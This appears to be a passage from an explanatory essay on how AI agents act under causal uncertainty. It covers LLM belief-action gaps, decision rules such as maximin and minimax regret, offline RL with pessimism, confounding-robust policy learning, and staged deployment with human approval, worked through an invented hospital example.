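An agent can also have the right information and not act on it. Schmied and colleagues tested this with slot machines and a standard algorithm called UCB. UCB takes each machine's average payoff, adds a bonus for machines the player has rarely tried, and picks the machine with the highest total. They asked Gemma 2 27B to write out the algorithm, calculate the totals and act on them. The model identified the right machine in 87% of its calculations. But even when the calculation was right, it chose that machine only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best machine among those it had already tried.

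This greediness limits how much the model can learn from acting, because an untried arm produces no data. With ten arms and 50 pulls, the model tried only about 65% of the arms on average, and with 20 arms only 45%. When the researchers started it with one pull of every arm, its results came close to those of UCB, so the model could use the evidence once it had it.

Reinforcement learning helped the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, to try 12% more of the arms. Adding a reward for each untried arm raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%. Copying records of UCB worked about as well as UCB itself. This fits the rule that copying is safe when the expert's choices depend only on what the learner can see. All these models date from 2024, and the researchers did not test larger ones.

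In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a newer open model that reasons before it acts. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the agent's position and the status of the key and door from its internal activity. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is how much less valuable an action is than the best action, given what the probes read.

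Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The agent didn't seem to have a clearer idea of where it was after reasoning, since the probes' estimates became less certain. In three examples where it walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked but chose that direction anyway.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate value models before and after reasoning. On new states, the first model predicted the agent's move 29.2% of the time and the second 45.2%, while guessing among the four directions would score 25%. The gap measured before reasoning therefore depends on values that barely explain the agent's behaviour.

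*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a similar gap in games with hidden information, such as a form of poker. Probes usually read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models reported them in words. Acting optimally on the probes' readings would have raised the models' winnings in about 95% of games. But adding those readings to the prompt didn't consistently help.

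A probe can find information that the model never uses, so these results don't prove that the models "knew" the answer in the ordinary sense. In the repeated games, the models were also instructed to reply with only the letter of their chosen action, so they couldn't reason in writing. Still, a good score on causal questions is weak evidence about what an agent will do.

### Where training by acting falls short

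Most reinforcement learning takes place in a simulator or another controlled environment, so its data show the effects of actions only in that environment. Suppose an engineer uses the invented hospital's original records to build a simulator that leaves out severity. Treated patients die more often in the simulator, as they do in the records. An agent could run a million randomised experiments in this simulator and would only grow more certain that it should withhold treatment, because the confounding is built into the simulator and experiments run there can't remove it.

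Even an accurate simulator can mislead if people adapt more slowly in training than in the real world. In the inflation example, suppose each training run lasts one year and starts with new people who expect no inflation. An agent that sets inflation to 4% will raise output by 4 points in every run. In the real world, the same people live through every year, and the gain disappears once they expect 4% inflation. Longer runs would reveal this only if the simulated people learned as real people do.

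Training in the real world would avoid both problems, but there the agent's experiments can harm people. Treating one patient in ten at random worked well at the first hospital, where the treatment saves lives. At the second hospital, where the records look identical but the treatment does harm, treating 100 patients a year would cause about 13 extra deaths. Before the first patient gets the treatment, the model has no data that distinguishes the two hospitals.

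## How can a model act safely when it cannot tell what an action will do?

A hospital has to decide whom to treat even when its records can't show whether a treatment helps. At the invented hospital, the records are consistent with a death rate between 18.5% and 68.5% if everyone gets the treatment, and between 12% and 62% if no one does. The ranges overlap, so neither option is certain to be better.

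### Choosing between overlapping ranges

Manski (2026) compares rules for choosing an action when its result is uncertain in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. One rule gives every possible state of the world a probability and picks the action with the best average result. He describes two others for people who can't justify any particular probabilities. Maximin picks the action with the best worst case. Minimax regret uses regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available, and picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

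We would most regret treating everyone if 68.5% died when only 12% would have died without treatment:

Largest regret from treating everyone: 68.5 − 12 = 56.5 points

Largest regret from treating no one: 62 − 18.5 = 43.5 points

Minimax regret therefore favours treating no one. So does maximin, because treating no one has the lower worst-case death rate, 62% instead of 68.5%. But treating no one actually leads to more deaths, 40% instead of 25%. Both rules pick the worse option because the ranges are calculated from the recorded death rates, and the treated patients in the records were sicker than the untreated ones.

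Manski also considers splitting patients at random. If the hospital treats 43.5% of them, its largest regret falls to 24.6 points. For records like these, *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives this figure as z × (1 − z), where z is the share of patients who get the treatment. In reality, 33.5% of patients would die under the split, compared with 30.5% now, because a random draw ignores what doctors see at the bedside.

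Keeping the doctors' current practice is also an option, and we know its result. Its maximum regret is 18.5 percentage points, which would occur if treating no one would have cut deaths to 12%. Under both rules, current practice is now a better choice than treating everyone, no one or a random 43.5% of patients. A model should therefore keep current practice until it has evidence for a change.

A hospital that follows maximin may never change what it does. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that in a broad class of such problems, maximin keeps the status quo regardless of the data. At the invented hospital, that would mean 55 more deaths per thousand patients every year than treating everyone.

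### What an experiment is worth

A fairly small trial could settle the question. Suppose the hospital assigns patients by coin toss to treatment or no treatment. The usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real difference. With death rates of 25% and 40%,

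n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.24) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

About 150 patients per arm are enough. At that size, the measured difference has a standard error of 5.3 points, so it must exceed about 10.5 points to be significant. Because the true difference is 15 points, four trials in five would find a significant difference, which no quantity of the original records could show.

Among the trial's 300 patients we would expect 97.5 deaths, six more than the 91.5 expected under the doctors' usual practice. In return, the trial would provide the knowledge needed to save 55 lives per thousand patients a year. Detecting an effect a tenth as large would take about a hundred times as many patients.

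Waiting for a significant result isn't always best either. Manski defines the regret from a decision rule as the probability of a wrong choice times the loss it causes. If the hospital keeps its current practice whenever the trial result isn't significant, it has a 20% chance of losing 5.5 points, an average loss of 1.1. If it adopts whichever arm did better, it has about a 0.25% chance of choosing wrongly and losing 15 points, an average loss of 0.04. However, it should also compare the winning arm with the 30.5% under its current practice. If the treatment helped severe patients and harmed mild ones, the doctors' own choices might do better than both arms.

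Kitagawa and Martinalli show that a policymaker who re-plans every period will still neglect experiments unless they account for what each action will teach them. In simulations based on American monetary policy carried out through surprises, treating estimated effects as exact typically led to almost eight times the regret of a rule that allowed for uncertainty.

### Staying close to the data

Often a model can't experiment and has to choose a policy from stored records alone, which is called offline reinforcement learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such a learner can easily overestimate the value of actions for which it has little data. The standard remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value that grows with the estimate's uncertainty.

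Suppose the penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of patients who got each option, and the hospital has also tried a new drug on four patients, who all survived:

| Option | Patients | Recorded survival | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 4 | 100% | 50 points | 50 |
| Usual treatment | 500 | 63% | 4.5 points | 58.5 |
| No treatment | 500 | 76% | 4.5 points | 71.5 |

Without the penalty, the model would give everyone a drug that only four people have taken, but the penalty moves that drug to last place. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), pessimistic methods can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. However, a pessimistic model will also pass over a new drug that really is excellent.

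The penalty doesn't stop the model from withholding the usual treatment, because the records contain plenty of treated and untreated patients, so both options are well within the support. With a million records, the penalties on these two options would shrink to 0.14 points, and the model's confidence in the wrong choice would be even higher. Staying within the support protects against actions with too few cases to judge, but not against confounding, which can be just as severe with plenty of cases. Offline methods commonly assume that there are no hidden confounders. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes that this assumption can't be verified from offline data.

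A different kind of pessimism does allow for hidden confounders. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on recordings of an expert program playing 12 Atari games, but hid part of the screen from the learners, such as the opponent in Pong. The expert hits the ball to the centre only when its opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better in the recordings than they are.

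Causal-DQN uses the recorded result for the action the expert took. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next situation. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it averaged 21.0, while three standard learners averaged between −20.8 and −20.4. Across all 12 games, it roughly matched the expert, which could see the whole screen.

These results are less conclusive about confounding than they look. One of the standard learners trained on its own play, so its data weren't confounded, and it did about as badly as the others. It started to improve only after about three million steps, but the comparison stopped at one million. Causal-DQN also gives low values to actions the expert rarely took, so it partly imitates the expert, and the main comparison doesn't include a plain imitator.

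At the invented hospital, the same calculation would give survival of at least 31.5% with treatment and at least 38% without it. Maximin compares these worst cases, so Causal-DQN would also stop the treatment. Survival would then be 60%, which meets the guarantee of at least 38% but is lower than the 69.5% under the doctors.

### Estimating a new policy from old choices

Before using a policy, we can try to estimate its results from records of what happened under another policy. This is called off-policy evaluation. In importance weighting, a common method, each recorded case counts in proportion to how likely the new policy is to choose the same action, relative to the old policy.

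Suppose a phone company's staff answered 1,000 complaints at random, with a voucher 80% of the time and a repair visit 20% of the time. Of the 800 customers who got a voucher, 480 stayed with the company, as did 140 of the 200 who got a visit. A new policy would send a repair visit 90% of the time. Each voucher case therefore counts 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 times and each visit 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times:

480 × 0.125 + 140 × 4.5 = 690

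The estimate is that 69% of customers would stay, and nobody has had to try the new policy.

The method becomes unreliable when the new policy often takes actions that were rare before. If staff had sent only 10 repair visits, each would count 90 times, and one customer's decision would move the estimate by nine points. Long tasks make this worse because a record's weight is the product of the weights at each step. After ten steps with a weight of 4.5 each, a single record would count about 3.4 million times. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

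Hidden confounding makes the weights wrong. To estimate deaths if everyone gets the treatment, the hospital should count each treated severe patient 1/0.9 = 1.11 times and each treated mild patient 1/0.1 = 10 times. This gives the correct estimate of 180 × 1.11 + 5 × 10 = 250 deaths. Without the severity column, the hospital would count every treated patient twice and estimate 370 deaths.

### Setting a limit on hidden confounding

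*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) deals with this by setting a limit, Γ, on how far hidden information can shift the odds of treatment, up or down. If the records imply a weight of W, the true weight must then lie between 1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1). At the invented hospital, W is 2 and the true weights are 1.11 and 10, so the right value of Γ is 9.

The next table shows the tightest ranges that different limits would give for the hospital. In the last column, the hospital changes its practice only if the worst case for a new policy is better than the current 30.5%.

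| Limit Γ | Deaths if everyone is treated | Deaths if no one is treated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 37% | 24% | Stop treatment |
| 1.5 | 30.8–46.3% | 20–30% | Stop treatment |
| 2 | 27.8–52.8% | 18–36% | No change |
| 9 | 20.6–65% | 13.3–57.8% | No change |

With a limit of 1.5, the hospital would stop all treatment and cause 95 extra deaths per thousand patients. A limit of 2 would prevent that, although it is also too low because its ranges exclude the true rates of 25% and 40%. Researchers often choose the limit, Γ, by leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much this changes the estimated odds of treatment. That works only if the hidden factor is no more important than the recorded ones, and the hospital recorded nothing comparable to severity.

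Kallus and Zhou prove that, with enough data and a large enough Γ, their method does no worse than a chosen baseline policy, provided the baseline depends only on recorded information. This rules out the doctors' practice as a baseline, because it depends on severity, which isn't recorded. A coin toss is allowed, but 32.5% of patients would die under it, so a policy could beat it and still be worse than the doctors.

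Kallus and Zhou's main real example is hormone therapy after menopause. In an observational study, women on hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. A parallel randomised trial had to stop its hormone arm early because heart disease was dangerously common in it. Using partly simulated data based on the two studies, they found that ordinary policy learning could cause harm in cases where their method improved on the baseline.

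Newer methods are less cautious for the same limit. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, compared four methods on simulated patients. The figures show how much each improved the average outcome over choosing treatments at random:

| Method | Γ = 2 | Γ = 6 | Γ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 1.31 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
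| Weighting plus a model of outcomes | 1.30 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Kallus and Zhou | 1.21 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Hess and colleagues | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

The ordinary methods were best when hidden confounding was weak but lost nearly all their advantage as it grew. The two robust methods were given the true Γ, which nobody would know in practice. In a separate test, Hess and colleagues' method still worked fairly well with the wrong value, while Kallus and Zhou's returned to the baseline when Γ was set too high. Hess and colleagues also added hidden confounding to data from a real stroke trial. Their method did best with Γ at 24, but the researchers could tell only because the trial had recorded the results of randomly assigned treatment.

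A hospital may want to return to the baseline. Hess and colleagues treat maximizing the worst-case outcome as equivalent to maximizing the worst-case improvement over a baseline. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that these goals can differ. They differ at the invented hospital, where treating no one has a better worst case than treating everyone for every limit in the table. A method that compares only those two policies would therefore stop treatment, while one that requires a guaranteed improvement over the doctors would stop it only at the two lowest limits.

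The choice of method can change who gets help. In data on the American preschool programme Head Start, Jin and colleagues found that an ordinary method would enrol no children, while theirs gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education. No new experiment tested which policy was better. They also suggest that a policy can let people choose for themselves when the ranges are too wide to justify assigning them, which makes use of what people know privately and the records lack.

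### Releasing an agent in stages

A company that deploys a language-model agent can control how the agent's actions take effect, which gives it an advantage over someone who has only old records. The table lists the main precautions against the three ways acting breaks a learned pattern: actions no longer have their old causes, people adapt, and the model changes its own later data.

| Precaution | What it helps with | Main cost |
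|---|---|---|
| Small, reversible steps | Limits the damage from all three, but corrects no forecasts | Slow learning |
| Staged release with a random comparison group | Actions losing their old causes; also keeps some data free of the model's influence | Delay, and some people get the worse option |
| Abstention | Actions losing their old causes, if the agent notices | Good changes don't happen |
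| Human approval | Actions losing their old causes, if reviewers know what the records lack | Staff time, and new confounding in the records |
| Trials in whole communities | People adapting | Many more participants and a longer wait |

Steps can be too small to produce results quickly. If the hospital followed the model's advice for only 10 patients a year, it would cause about one extra death a year instead of 95, but it would take 15 years to fill one arm of the trial. Not every step can be reversed. An agent can restore a file from a backup, but it can't unsend an email. And many small steps in one direction can change what people expect, as Leeper and Zha's four-year intervention did.

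In a staged release, the phone company might start with 2% of complaints and toss a coin for each one to decide whether the agent or a person handles it. The toss has to come before the agent sees the complaint, or the agent might take only the easy ones. Complaints that the agent passes on to staff should still count towards its results. The company can then compare the two groups without knowing why staff used to choose as they did. If the agent does better, its share can rise to 10%, then 50%, while a few per cent of complaints stay with staff permanently. But a small trial can easily miss rare harms. If the agent causes a serious problem once in 10,000 complaints, the first 1,000 have a 90% chance of including none.

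Abstention works only if the agent recognises what it doesn't know. Leban and colleagues' pass rates cover more than abstention, so a company can't learn from them how often an agent will abstain. Their test also starts a new conversation for each task, so it doesn't measure any effects that build up across tasks.

Human approval can supply information the model lacks. Suppose the hospital's model advises against all treatment, but doctors overrule it for 80% of severe patients. The death rate is then 32%, compared with 40% if they always followed the advice. If busy doctors overrule it for only 20% of severe patients, the rate is 38%.

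But approval also makes the model look better than it is. When doctors overrule it for 80% of severe patients, 26.7% of untreated patients die, compared with 40% of treated ones. Retraining the model on these records would strongly reinforce its original advice, because the doctors followed that advice mainly when it was least dangerous. The hospital could record every overruled decision, but it would still need to assign treatment at random in some cases to measure the treatment's effect.

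None of this shows what happens when everyone uses the agent. Suppose an agent watches a clinic's website and books cancelled appointments, which cuts the average wait from 20 days to 5 for the 1% of patients in a trial. The agent doesn't add appointments, so the other 99% wait about 0.15 days longer on average. The trial measures a benefit of 15 days, but if every patient gets the agent, the average wait is still 20 days. Manski's basic set-up rules out this problem by assuming that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. A trial can also miss the effect of changed expectations, as the central bank's coin-toss experiment with inflation would.

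A better test would give the agent to every patient at some clinics and none at others, and run long enough for people to adapt. This takes more participants, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. If differences between clinics account for 5% of the variation and each clinic supplies 50 patients, a trial that would otherwise need 150 people per arm would need about 520, spread over 11 clinics. Patients would also have to stay with their own clinic. A central bank can't run such a trial, because it has only one economy.
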